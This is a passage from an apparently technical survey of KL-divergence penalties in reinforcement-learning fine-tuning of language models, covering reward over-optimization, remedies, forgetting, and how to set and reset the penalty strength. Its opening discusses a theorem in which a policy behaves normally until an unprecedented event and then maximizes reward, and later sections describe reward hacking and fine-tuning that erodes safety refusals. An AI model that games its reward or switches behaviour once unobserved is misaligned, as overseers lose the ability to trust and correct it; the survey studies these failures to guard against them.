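They also prove a theorem about an idealized imitator that gives weight to every computable explanation of its data, with more weight on those with shorter programs. One such explanation is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event and then maximize the reward. Its program is only slightly longer than the normal one, and both fit all past data equally well. If it is 29 bits longer, the imitator must give it at least 2⁻²⁹ times the weight of the normal explanation. After the event, a policy can follow the reward-maximizing explanation and add about 20 nats in total to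 its KL divergence from the imitator.

More training data barely helps, because the theorem requires only a simple event that hasn't happened yet, and the complexity of the simplest such event grows extremely slowly. The experiment doesn't confirm the theorem, as Cohen and colleagues say. The theorem relies on a strategy being simple because it maximizes reward, and silence was simple for a different reason.

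The proposed remedy is a more cautious reference. It would give each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible explanation of people's behavior gives it, and assign the leftover probability to asking a person for help. With high probability, such a reference never makes an action more likely than the people it imitates would, so a KL limit measured from it is at least as strict as one measured from them. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this reference for a language model.

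A KL divergence of ten nats was enough for the teacher to go wrong, while the summarizer of Ono and colleagues was still improving at several times that divergence. The tasks differ, but a limit tight enough to rule out every bad strategy that needs little divergence may also rule out most of the improvements fine-tuning is meant to produce.

### Correcting the reward instead

Wang and colleagues object that keeping the policy near a reference suppresses valuable improvements and doesn't determine what the policy should optimize. The penalty narrows the search to policies closer to the reference, but it doesn't correct the reward's errors on those policies.

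Their alternative guards against errors in the reward by choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across all reward functions within a total distance δ of the proxy. A policy's regret under a reward function is its shortfall from the best policy for that function. A more common robust method maximizes the worst-case reward, which can be too pessimistic. In their experiments, that method's gold reward peaked during training at 0.79, below PPO's 1.20 and GRPO's 1.27, while the regret method's peaked at 1.43. These peaks don't measure how far each method's gold reward fell afterwards.

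The exact solution hedges by spreading probability across the highest-scoring responses, without regard to the reference. In the three-answer example with δ = 1, it gives C 75 percent, B 25 percent and A nothing. This is a poor hedge if C is really worth 0. The reference hardly ever produces C, which is the best clue that C's score might be wrong, but the method doesn't use it. As δ grows, the solution approaches equal probabilities for all possible responses, including gibberish. The practical algorithm is safer because it works only with responses that the policy samples.

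Ono and colleagues try to identify the unreliable scores. A typical reward model computes a list of numbers, or features, for each response and takes a weighted sum. They calculate how much the weights in that sum would have to change to move a response to the other side of its group's average, which would reverse the direction in which training pushes its probability:

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|},$$

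where A_j is the response's score minus the group's average, h_j is its list of features, and h̄ is the average list for the group. A response that is 0.5 above the average but has unusual features, at a distance of 10, gets a value of 0.05. One that is only 0.3 above the average at a distance of 2 gets 0.15 and counts as more reliable. The method reduces the influence of responses with low values.

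On the 1-billion-parameter summarizer, it finished with a win rate of 60.0 percent, compared with 21.0 percent for the KL penalty alone and the 55.8 percent that perfect early stopping would have achieved. The advantage was much smaller or absent elsewhere. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it finished at 66.0 percent, close to the KL penalty's 66.9 percent, while a method that keeps the policy to responses the original model could plausibly give reached 78.3 percent. An ensemble of three reward models reached only 6.1 percent on the smaller summarizer. The ensemble lowers a score when its members disagree, so it doesn't penalize mistakes they all make.

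The most direct way to correct the reward model is to collect new labels. When Ono and colleagues periodically retrained it on the current policy's responses, the KL-penalized run finished at 57.6 percent instead of 21.0 percent. Their labels came from the gold model and cost little, but a team using human labelers would have to pay for each new round.

Another option is to keep a general limit but measure distance differently. The chi-squared divergence is

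$$\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-1.$$

The chi-squared divergence, χ², grows with the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. If the errors have a finite standard deviation σ under the reference, the average error can't rise by more than σ√χ², however heavy the tails are. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that gained 1,500 in proxy reward had a KL divergence of only 0.03 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 10¹².

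*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proves that limiting chi-squared divergence from the reference policy can guarantee some improvement in true reward if the proxy and true rewards are correlated under that policy. Chi-squared penalties also prevented over-optimization better than KL penalties in the paper's four test settings, including training a language model on human preferences. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a chi-squared term to DPO. The resulting method's guarantees depend only on how well the data cover the responses of a good policy, and in a summarization test its summaries declined in quality less than DPO's as training continued.

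The drawback is that the chi-squared divergence is also large for rare responses that deserve their high scores. Raising a correct answer's probability from 1 percent to 100 percent gives a KL divergence of 4.6 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 99. If the starting probability is one in a million, the figures are 13.8 nats and about a million. A chi-squared penalty therefore suits a reward that can't be trusted on unusual responses better than one that scores rare correct solutions reliably.

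Defenders of a general limit can reply that every targeted correction assumes something about where the errors are. Gradient regularization assumes they are sharp, an ensemble assumes its members will disagree about them, and the method of Ono and colleagues assumes they depend on small changes in the reward model's final weights. The KL bound requires only that large errors be sufficiently rare among the reference model's own responses, which a team can at least partly check by sampling.

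The experiments support combining KL regularization with discounting unreliable training signals. Ono and colleagues kept a KL penalty of 0.01 while down-weighting unreliable responses. Wang and colleagues dropped the penalty from the objective, but their algorithm still measures the KL divergence from the reference model and treats the reward as less reliable as that divergence grows.

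## Does the penalty prevent collapse and forgetting in long training?

A reward that checks final answers avoids most of the errors that make a learned reward model misleading, but during long training runs, test scores may still fall while training scores rise, outputs may turn into nonsense, and the model may lose old skills. Developers often rely on the KL penalty to prevent all three problems, but in experiments it has done so only partly.

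### Test scores that fall while training scores rise

*ARMOR* examines runs in which a model keeps improving on its training problems while getting worse at new ones. The reward measures correctness in both cases, so the problem is how the model generalizes.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter math model, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty. They saved the checkpoint just before its accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, began to fall. They then resumed training from that checkpoint at several penalty strengths, with the checkpoint itself as the reference. (Performance deteriorated rapidly when they used the original base model as the reference instead.)

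| β after resuming | Accuracy on AIME24 |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fell immediately |
| 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 | Improved briefly at best, then fell |
| 1 | Didn't fall, but stopped improving |

A β of 1 is unusually strong. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value for verifiable rewards, and DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model, was trained with 0.001. Even at β = 1, though, the optimal policy improves on the reference. The training method divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so for a problem that the reference solves half the time, the penalty's effective strength is 0.5. The optimal success rate is then 88 percent under reverse KL and 81 percent under forward KL. The stagnation therefore probably came from slow learning, or from gains on training problems that didn't carry over to new ones.

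A strong penalty doesn't always slow learning, either. In experiments with much smaller models, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* combined β = 1 with the same division by the standard deviation. Training needed about as many successful groups of responses as it did with neither change.

### Why the penalty only delayed the fall

*ARMOR* attributes the failure to the direction of the penalty. Raising β shrank reverse KL much more than forward KL. Under this explanation, the policy settled on shortcuts that worked for the training problems and lost some of the reference model's methods that would have worked on other problems.

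The direction of the KL divergence can't fully explain the failure. The main runs put the k3 estimator in the loss, which pulls the policy toward the forward-KL optimum, but runs with k2, which has the reverse-KL gradient, failed in the same way. Both estimators use only responses from the current policy, so, as in the abstention experiments, neither can steadily pull the policy back toward behavior it has almost stopped producing.

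The remedy puts the missing responses back into the training data. Each group of responses to a problem includes one correct response drawn from the reference, called an anchor. The method drops the KL penalty and changes the probability ratio that clipping restricts, from π/π_old to

$$\frac{\alpha\pi+(1-\alpha)\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\alpha\pi_{\text{old}}+(1-\alpha)\pi_{\text{ref}}}.$$

This allows larger steps for tokens that are likely under the reference. Suppose the current policy gives a token a probability of 1 percent and the reference gives it 50 percent. With α = 0.8 and a clipping range of 0.2, the token can reach 3.7 percent before clipping removes the incentive to raise it further, compared with 1.2 percent under the ordinary ratio.

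The researchers applied the remedy to the best checkpoint from three runs, two using DAPO and one using QAE, which compares each reward with a quantile of the group's rewards instead of the average. The table gives results in percent before and after the extra training.

| | Average math accuracy | Math problems solved in at least one of 16 tries | Graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
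| DAPO, 7 billion parameters | 40.6 → 45.8 | 60.5 → 62.3 | 38.3 → 42.5 |
| QAE, 7 billion | 43.1 → 44.8 | 56.8 → 56.8 | 40.8 → 39.0 |
| DAPO, 8 billion | 45.6 → 54.3 | 70.6 → 72.2 | 49.9 → 56.3 |

Average accuracy rose much more than the share of problems solved at least once, so most of the gain came from solving the same problems more reliably. The checkpoints were chosen by their AIME24 scores, which inflates the results on that test, but the DAPO models also improved on two other math tests.

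Both the new ratio and the anchors mattered. With the new ratio but no anchors, accuracy on AIME24 rose from 37 to above 40 percent and then collapsed. Training stayed stable with anchors and an ordinary objective, but accuracy peaked lower. The full method recovered a run that had already declined, though it did better when it started from the peak. It requires extra computation because the trainer has to sample from the reference until it finds a correct response.

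### Systems that dropped the penalty and systems that kept it

Some recipes, including the GRPO variants DAPO and GSPO, leave the penalty out. According to *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the aim is to improve the model's capacity to learn.

*Kevin* (2025) describes a similar decision in more detail. A model being trained to write CUDA kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors, began producing nonsensical and repetitive text. Its developers added a KL penalty with β = 0.001, but the reward stopped rising. They removed the penalty and aggressively limited the size of each gradient instead, which worked.

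If rewards are on a scale of about 1, a β of 0.001 should barely change the optimum, so the plateau in that run probably came from the optimization process. The k3 estimator, which GRPO usually uses to estimate KL, occasionally produces huge gradients, and these may have caused the plateau. A difference between two runs could also be due to chance.

DeepSeek-R1 kept a small penalty, and DeepSeek-V3.2's objective still includes one, with the corrected gradient described earlier. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai et al., 2025) gives one reason to keep the penalty. When a model was trained on a sequence of tasks, removing the penalty didn't lower its final accuracy but made training much less stable late in the sequence.

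The penalty also helps somewhat when the reward itself favors collapse. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studies rewards that are based on a model's confidence in its own answers and can be computed without correct solutions. A model can raise such a reward by becoming certain of every answer, right or wrong. A penalty of 0.005 slowed the rise in certainty and the loss of entropy in a 7-billion-parameter model under all four rewards tested. It moderately reduced collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

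It is reasonable either to use the penalty or to leave it out. The penalty can control updates, but so can gradient limits and anchors, and a weak penalty doesn't reliably prevent decline during a long training run.

### Forgetting after one new task

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even with no penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model separately on math, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They used GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no explicit KL penalty, and compared this with supervised fine-tuning of the same models on example answers.

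Dozens of models were trained with different settings to compare the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning a new skill and preserving scores on unrelated tests. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while leaving those scores nearly unchanged, but supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply after training on math.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by proposing that reinforcement learning reweights responses the model already gives. In the earlier problem with two correct proofs, the reference model produces one 30 percent of the time and the other 2 percent. A policy that always succeeds and keeps the relative odds of the two proofs has a reverse KL of about 1.1 nats. Supervised training on only the rarer proof would push the model toward a policy that also always succeeds but has a reverse KL of 3.9 nats.

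One test of the idea used a small task in which a network labels images of digits and any even label counts as correct for an even digit. The network had also learned to classify clothing, and forgetting was measured by how much of that skill it lost. The KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digit task alone, explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. In the language models it explained 71 percent.

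Longer or more aggressive training could produce this correlation by raising both divergence and forgetting, but they also ran an experiment that changed the divergence directly. They worked out which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original predictions and used those for supervised training. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

These results suggest that keeping the divergence small matters, and that an explicit penalty isn't the only way to do it. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the resistance to forgetting to training on the model's own current responses, not to the KL penalty. In its experiments, supervised training caused substantially less forgetting when the researchers regenerated the training responses from the current model at every epoch (one pass through the data). Responses generated once by the initial model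 weren't enough.

Adding a reverse-KL penalty to ordinary supervised training doesn't seem to be a good way to prevent forgetting. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) tested penalty strengths from 0.001 to 0.1 on an 8-billion-parameter model, using financial questions and science as the new tasks. Weak penalties left forgetting essentially unchanged, and stronger ones could slow learning of the new task without restoring the old abilities.

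### Forgetting over a sequence of tasks

Luo and colleagues argue that earlier tests made forgetting look milder than it is. Lai and colleagues, for example, used datasets released two to seven years before the model, so its pretraining data may have included similar material. Luo and colleagues chose five image-and-text tasks released between May and October 2025: medical questions, navigation, math, puzzles and financial charts. They trained vision-language models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the tasks one after another.

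The table shows average accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model, in percent. CPO is the method that they propose.

| | Right after training on each task | After all five tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 22.5 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3 | 48.5 | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 14.1 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 2.4 |

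Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but it still caused a lot. General abilities also declined. The model's average on outside benchmarks fell from 59.5 before training to 53.1 with GRPO and 44.9 with supervised fine-tuning.

Nearly all of the KL penalty's apparent benefit in this table comes from navigation, where final accuracy was 32.7 percent with the penalty and 15.3 percent without it. Accuracy on medical questions and puzzles was lower with the penalty. Across the three model sizes, the penalty consistently reduced learning of new tasks but didn't consistently improve final accuracy.

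Luo and colleagues trace the weakness to the fact that GRPO measures the divergence only on the new task's prompts. They prove that the change in expected reward on an old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{H\,\bar D}{2}},$$

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum number of tokens in a response, and D̄ is the average forward KL per token on the old task. For a reward of 0 or 1 and responses of up to 200 tokens, a D̄ of 0.0001 limits the loss to 10 percentage points. At 0.01 the limit is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. A divergence measured on the new task limits the loss only if the two tasks are similar enough.

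This is compatible with the results in *RL's Razor*, where Shenfeld and colleagues trained each model on one new task and tested mainly broad abilities. In that setting, divergence on the new task may have been a fair guide to changes elsewhere. But a model that learns five unfamiliar tasks in a row can lose recently acquired skills, and each new task adds more drift.

CPO needs no data from old tasks. After each task, it records which weights changed the most and penalizes further changes to them during later tasks. Protecting an equal number of randomly chosen weights left final accuracy at 56.2 percent, about the same as GSPO's 55.9, so the choice of weights matters.

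### Measuring the penalty on old prompts

Developers who still have prompts from an earlier task can compute the penalty on them. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on math and then on general chat. During the chat stage, its method, CoKL, computes the penalty on separate prompts, using only those that the reference model answered correctly.

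CoKL penalizes the forward KL between the two models' distributions over correct responses only. A policy that moves all its probability from wrong answers to correct ones incurs no penalty if it keeps the reference's odds among the correct ones. In the two-proof example, the policy could solve the problem every time without penalty as long as the first proof stayed 15 times as likely as the second. The method removes the regularization bias but keeps the reference's preferences among correct answers.

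The next table puts results on a relative scale. For math, 100 is the score before chat training and 0 is the score after chat training without a penalty. For chat, 0 is the score before chat training and 100 is the score after chat training without a penalty.

| Penalty | Math: 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | Chat: 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse KL | 68 | 26 | −340 | 85 | 102 | 78 |
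| Forward KL | 71 | 73 | 45 | 93 | 98 | 102 |
| Training on the reference's correct answers | 74 | 73 | 43 | 95 | 98 | 104 |
| CoKL | 72 | 75 | 46 | 101 | 101 | 104 |

The −340 means that the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, lost on average more than four times as much math ability with a reverse-KL penalty as it did without one. That could still be a modest number of points if it lost little without the penalty.

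Forward KL retained much more math in the two larger models, probably for the same reason that anchors helped in the long math runs. Forward KL's training signal comes from the reference's responses, so the policy keeps training on methods it might otherwise stop sampling. Training on the reference's correct answers, a simpler method, retained about as much math as CoKL. CoKL's main advantage was better chat performance in the two smaller models.

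Luo and colleagues' results and the math-then-chat experiment both suggest that a penalty measured on the new task's prompts gives weak and inconsistent protection against forgetting. Rehearsing the reference model's good answers to old prompts works better, but a developer has to keep those prompts and know which abilities are worth preserving.

### Later fine-tuning

A model that keeps its skills through one training run may lose them in the next. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, tried to prevent this during the first run. They trained two open models, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions or grade-school math. Such fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the new data contain nothing harmful.

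Their method, FRPO, maximizes the lowest average reward among all policies within a fixed KL divergence of the trained one. These policies stand for the models that later fine-tuning might produce. In practice, FRPO replaces the average reward in the training objective with

$$-\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[e^{-r(y)/\lambda}\big],$$

where λ sets how heavily bad responses count (it isn't the precision from the theory of choice). Suppose one policy always earns 0.8, while another earns 1 for 80 percent of its responses and 0 for the rest. Their averages are equal, but at λ = 0.2 the first scores 0.8 and the second only 0.32. The second is fragile because a shift of just 0.22 nats is enough to make half its responses bad.

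FRPO preserved both refusals and math ability better than GRPO did. After training on math, a GRPO model and an FRPO model with λ = 2 both solved 73.0 percent of a set of math problems. After further fine-tuning on code, the GRPO model solved 42.3 percent and the FRPO model solved 64.5 percent, averaged over three fine-tuning seeds. Their final coding scores were almost equal.

FRPO also keeps the usual KL penalty toward the model from before safety training. When Sabbaghi and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, a weaker penalty (smaller β) made the safety training harder to undo with later fine-tuning. They explain that a strong penalty leaves the method too little room to find a policy whose reward stays high when the policy shifts.

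The formula for the ordinary penalized optimum suggests another reason. Suppose the reference model complies with half of all harmful requests, and refusing has a reward 1 point higher than complying. The optimal policy then complies 12 percent of the time at β = 0.5 and 0.005 percent of the time at β = 0.1. To bring compliance back to 50 percent, later fine-tuning would need a reverse KL of 0.43 nats from the β = 0.5 policy and 4.3 nats from the β = 0.1 policy.

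Even a margin of 4.3 nats is small, because most of the later fine-tuning runs the researchers tried moved the model by 0.02 to 0.3 nats per token, or 2 to 30 nats over a 100-token response.

The finding about β comes only from models trained with FRPO, at penalty strengths that kept the model helpful and its entropy roughly constant. It doesn't show that weakening the penalty in ordinary GRPO would make refusals last longer, and a penalty weak enough to damage helpfulness would defeat the purpose.

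### Agreement between training runs

In theory, the penalty should make runs with different random seeds agree more closely, because it leaves a single optimal policy, while a reward of 0 or 1 alone would leave many. But few experiments have compared how much runs vary across seeds with and without a penalty.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run with the same data and settings, changing only the seed. Scores varied between runs by about twice the sampling error that researchers usually report.

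*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports results from three seeds for models trained with reinforcement learning to write code. The standard deviation of the success rate across seeds was about 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points for 7-billion-parameter models and at most 0.5 for 32-billion-parameter ones. If math accuracy varies between runs as much as the smaller models' success rate did, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.4 points. For example, the 1.7-point gain in math accuracy after QAE training could then easily be chance.

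Runs can also vary more in how they fail than in how often they succeed. In one setting, the 32-billion-parameter models succeeded 61.7 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Their programs exceeded resource limits 17.3 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) directly compared fine-tuning with and without a forward-KL penalty. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, so that its word probabilities would better predict how long people look at each word while reading. They trained and tested both versions on every pairing of three eye-tracking datasets, with three seeds each. The penalty strength of 500 is less extreme than it sounds because the reward was a squared error in milliseconds, often in the thousands.

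The standard error across seeds was smaller with the penalty in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and data, equal in four and larger in one. Averaged over all 27, the penalty cut the standard error by about two thirds and the improvement in prediction by about one third, so the runs varied less even relative to how much they had learned.

This is encouraging evidence for the penalty, but the setting is far from current reinforcement learning because the models were small and the training didn't depend on sampling responses. Each seed also selected a different part of the training data, so the smaller spread may partly reflect lower sensitivity to the data. The comparison covers only how well the models predicted reading times, so models from two runs with nearly equal scores could still have generated quite different text.

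## Choosing the strength of the penalty

In choosing β, a developer trades off two bounds from earlier sections. If no response's reward is off by more than ε, the optimum moves by a total variation distance of at most ε/(2β). The optimum's expected reward is at most β ln(1/p) below the maximum, where p is the probability that the reference gives a best response. Raising β tightens the first bound and loosens the second.

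### A test for whether a suitable β exists

Suppose the developer can accept a change in the policy of up to t and a loss of reward of up to ℓ. Both bounds then guarantee success for any β in the range

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2t}\;\le\;\beta\;\le\;\frac{\ell}{\ln(1/p)}.$$

The range contains at least one value when ε ln(1/p) is no larger than 2tℓ.

In the three-answer example, the best answer, C, has a reference probability of 1 percent. With ε = 0.01, t = 0.1 and ℓ = 0.1, the test requires a β of at least 0.05 and at most 0.022, which is impossible. But β = 0.1 meets both aims. It gives a loss of 0.084, and an exact calculation shows that reward errors of up to 0.01 move the policy by at most 0.03. Every β below about 0.104 works, because C's lead of 0.5 over the next-best answer is too large for such small errors to overturn.

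The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a β that fails them may still be safe. Each bound has to hold for the worst possible set of rewards, and no single set is the worst for both. The policy is most sensitive when responses have nearly equal rewards, but then it loses little reward by giving the slightly worse one.

Sometimes no β keeps both the change in behavior and the loss of reward within acceptable limits. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, their rewards differ by 0.2, and each reward may be off by 0.1. The errors could erase the gap, which would return the optimum to an even split. To keep the resulting change in probability below 0.1, the better answer's probability has to stay below 60 percent, which lowers the expected reward by at least 0.08 compared with always giving the better answer. If the developer can accept a loss of only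 0.05, no β meets both limits, and the developer needs a more accurate reward.

The developer chooses t and ℓ but has to estimate ε and p. For a learned reward, the developer can retrain the reward model on different data and compare the two versions' scores for the same responses. This comparison measures the typical disagreement on sampled responses, but the bound depends on the largest error on any response. The comparison also misses mistakes that both versions make. If the reward is a check that returns 0 or 1, a single mistake is an error of 1, so guaranteeing t = 0.1 would require β = 5. At that β, the optimal policy raises a 50 percent success rate only to 55 percent.

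Estimating p is easiest with a verifiable reward, because p is then the reference's success rate. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, average 1/p over prompts and call the result response coverage. It is the expected number of samples needed to see a best response, and the average loss is at most β times its logarithm. Because of the logarithm, misjudging p by a factor of ten changes the bound by only 2.3β.

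With a learned reward, nobody knows which response scores highest, and it may well be gibberish. A more practical benchmark for the optimum is a policy that samples from the reference but keeps only the top-scoring 1 percent of responses. That policy's divergence from the reference is ln 100, or about 4.6, so the optimum's expected reward is at most 4.6β below the average score of the top 1 percent.

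### Fixed values and KL targets

These calculations give only a starting point, since trained policies rarely reach the optimum and the code may rescale β. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* describes the standard approach as training a separate model at each of several values of β and comparing the models.

A sweep over β should include the starting model, which is the limit as β becomes very large. In *Where to Look* (2026), a study of models that explore a scene to reach a target viewpoint, the starting model succeeded 24.8 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning lowered this to 15.0 percent at β = 0.05 and 9.4 percent at β = 0.01. Comparing only the two trained models would not have shown that training made both worse. A larger β might have reduced the damage, but these results don't suggest that it would have produced a gain.

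*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends a β of at least 0.001. It warns of over-optimization, in which held-out scores typically fall between steps 100 and 300 while the reward still rises.

Another approach is to choose the divergence and let β adjust itself. Ziegler and colleagues did this for some experiments so that runs with different seeds would be easier to compare. After each update they measured the relative error and changed β accordingly:

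$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" adjusts the penalty coefficient β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, which is 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for positive sentiment. With a target of 10 nats, a divergence of 10.5 raises β by 0.5 percent per update, and a divergence of 12 or more raises it by the maximum of 2 percent. Doubling β therefore takes at least 35 updates.

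A developer who sets a target for the KL divergence and lets a controller adjust β to meet it doesn't need to know the scale of the reward. In the three-answer example, a target of 0.25 nats leads to a β of about 0.4. If every reward doubled, the controller would settle at a β of about 0.8 and the policy would be the same.

However, the budget can make behavior less stable. Suppose the only prompt has two answers that are equally likely under the reference, and one scores a millionth higher. To reach a KL divergence of 0.25 nats, the controller keeps lowering β until that answer has a probability of 84 percent. If a retrained reward model reversed the difference, its probability would drop to 16 percent. In practice the target is an average over many prompts, so β falls this far only if rewards barely differ on most of them.

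A lower limit on β restores the continuity bound. The controller in *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) keeps β between 0.02 and 0.15, and multiplies or divides it by 1.5 whenever the divergence is more than 20 percent away from a target of 0.03. It can cross its whole range in five steps, while the rule of Ziegler and colleagues would need about 100. Faster control can make β overshoot, because the policy takes time to respond. *Pixelis* (2026) therefore also uses the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing, and reports that this settles sooner and overshoots less than a purely proportional rule.

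KL targets can be compared only when they are in the same units. *Pixelis* aims for 0.15 nats per token, which is 75 nats for a 500-token response. Ziegler and colleagues set their targets for whole 24-token continuations, which works out to 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token.

Adaptive control is still in use. For example, *ClaHF* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to text classifiers. But the developer still has to choose a KL target, and the right one can vary a lot between tasks, as it did between the summarizer and the silent teacher. The developer may therefore need to try several targets, just as others try several values of β.

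### Different strengths for different prompts

A single β can be too strong for hard problems and needlessly weak for easy ones. At β = 0.1, for example, the optimum's success rate is only 2.2 percent on a problem that the reference solves once in a million tries. *expo* (2026) multiplies β by a function of the model's accuracy on the current batch, which weakens the penalty on hard batches and strengthens it on easy ones. The function has upper and lower limits, so β stays within the same order of magnitude.

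The adjustment uses the average accuracy of a batch, so a hard problem in an easy batch still gets a strong penalty. The penalty also grows as the model improves, which could undo some of what the model has learned. For the one-in-a-million problem, the optimal success rate is 62 percent at β = 0.07. If better results on other problems pushed β back up to 0.1, the optimal rate would fall back to 2.2 percent.

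β can also follow a schedule and fall as training proceeds. Ackermann and colleagues, whose falling β did less well than reference resets, suggest that a schedule lets the policy leave a region where the reward model is accurate, whereas a reset anchors the policy there.

### Resetting the reference

The reference is initially the original model. The trainer optimizes reward minus the KL penalty for some steps, copies the current policy into the reference, and continues. The penalty then measures distance from the copy, so it starts again from zero.

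The table follows this process in the three-answer example with β = 0.5, assuming that each stage reaches its optimum.

| Stages completed | Probability of C | KL from the latest reference | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 38% | 0.18 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 64% | 0.15 | 2.68 |
| 5 | 83% | 0.09 | 3.58 |

Each stage moves the policy by at most 0.18 nats, but after five stages it is 3.58 nats from the original. With a fixed reference, the penalty grows as the policy moves away, and the policy stops where the extra reward no longer exceeds the extra penalty. Resetting the reference to the current policy removes the penalty for the distance already covered, so the penalty no longer limits how far the policy moves in total.

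As noted earlier, k exact stages at β are equivalent to a single run at β/k. Zhang and Zhang (2026) also prove this in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*. Resets are therefore still subject to the trade-off between the two bounds. The limit on lost reward shrinks to β ln(1/p)/k, but an error in the reward counts again at every stage, so the limit on the policy's movement grows to kε/(2β). In the example, errors of 0.01 can move the policy by at most 0.01 in one stage and 0.05 over five. Because the number of resets helps determine the penalty's strength, it needs to be chosen as carefully as β.

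If the end point is the same, the reason to prefer resets must lie in how training gets there. Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the base model gives the best response at least one time in six, and prove that ordinary gradient training still drives that response's probability close to zero while the expected reward keeps rising. Recovery can then take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the required accuracy. This "coverage collapse" happens even with exact gradients. A penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent it, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy pulls the policy back only after most of the damage is done.

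The three-answer example shows how the best response can become less likely during training. Suppose each answer has its own adjustable score, the penalty is negligible, and the policy currently gives A 30 percent, B 69 percent and C 1 percent. The gradient for each score is the answer's probability times its reward minus the average reward. This is 0.100 for B and only 0.006 for C, although C has the higher reward. B's score rises so much faster than C's that C's probability falls.

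With resets, each stage can use a strong penalty, with β about as large as the range of the reward. This keeps the policy in a region where the gradient is informative, and the number of steps grows only polynomially. The proof covers policies that adjust weights on fixed features, and it requires each stage to end extremely close to its optimum. With ten stages and a base model that gives the best response one time in six, the allowed error is about 0.000008 nats per stage. Huang and colleagues note that practitioners commonly take only one to four gradient steps before collecting new responses, so the theorem supports the general idea better than it supports any existing training method.

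Zhang and Zhang's method averaged 46.6 across five math benchmarks when the reference was periodically reset and 33.0 when it was fixed. Its updates depend directly on the ratio between the policy and the reference, so the gain from resetting might be smaller for an algorithm such as GRPO, where the penalty is a separate term.

Other developers have used resets for more practical reasons. ProRL is a 2025 recipe for prolonged training. According to Huang and colleagues, its developers found that the penalty toward a fixed reference could dominate the loss and slow the policy's updates, so they reset the reference periodically. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports replacing the reference every 400 steps when training a 32-billion-parameter model, with β = 0.001. For rewards between 0 and 1, this β is about a thousandth of the strength the theory calls for, so the run provides little evidence about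 whether strong penalties work with resets.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a moving reference to limit how fast the policy changes. Its reward favors shorter reasoning, and a policy that changes too fast can learn to stop early and forget how to reason. Regularly resetting the reference lets answers become much shorter over the whole run but only slightly shorter in each stage.

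*What Broke & Why* advises against resetting the reference when it is supposed to preserve the base model's abilities. It recommends a fixed reference with a larger β or an earlier stop, and describes resets every 100 steps or so as safe only for algorithms designed around a moving reference. Each reset also returns the measured divergence to zero, which makes it less useful as the usual warning sign. A team that uses resets should also track the divergence from the original model.

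### Adjusting the strength after training

A developer can also approximate a different β without any further training. Since the optimal policy and the reference together determine the reward up to a constant, multiplying log(π*/π_ref) by a number m gives the optimum at β/m:

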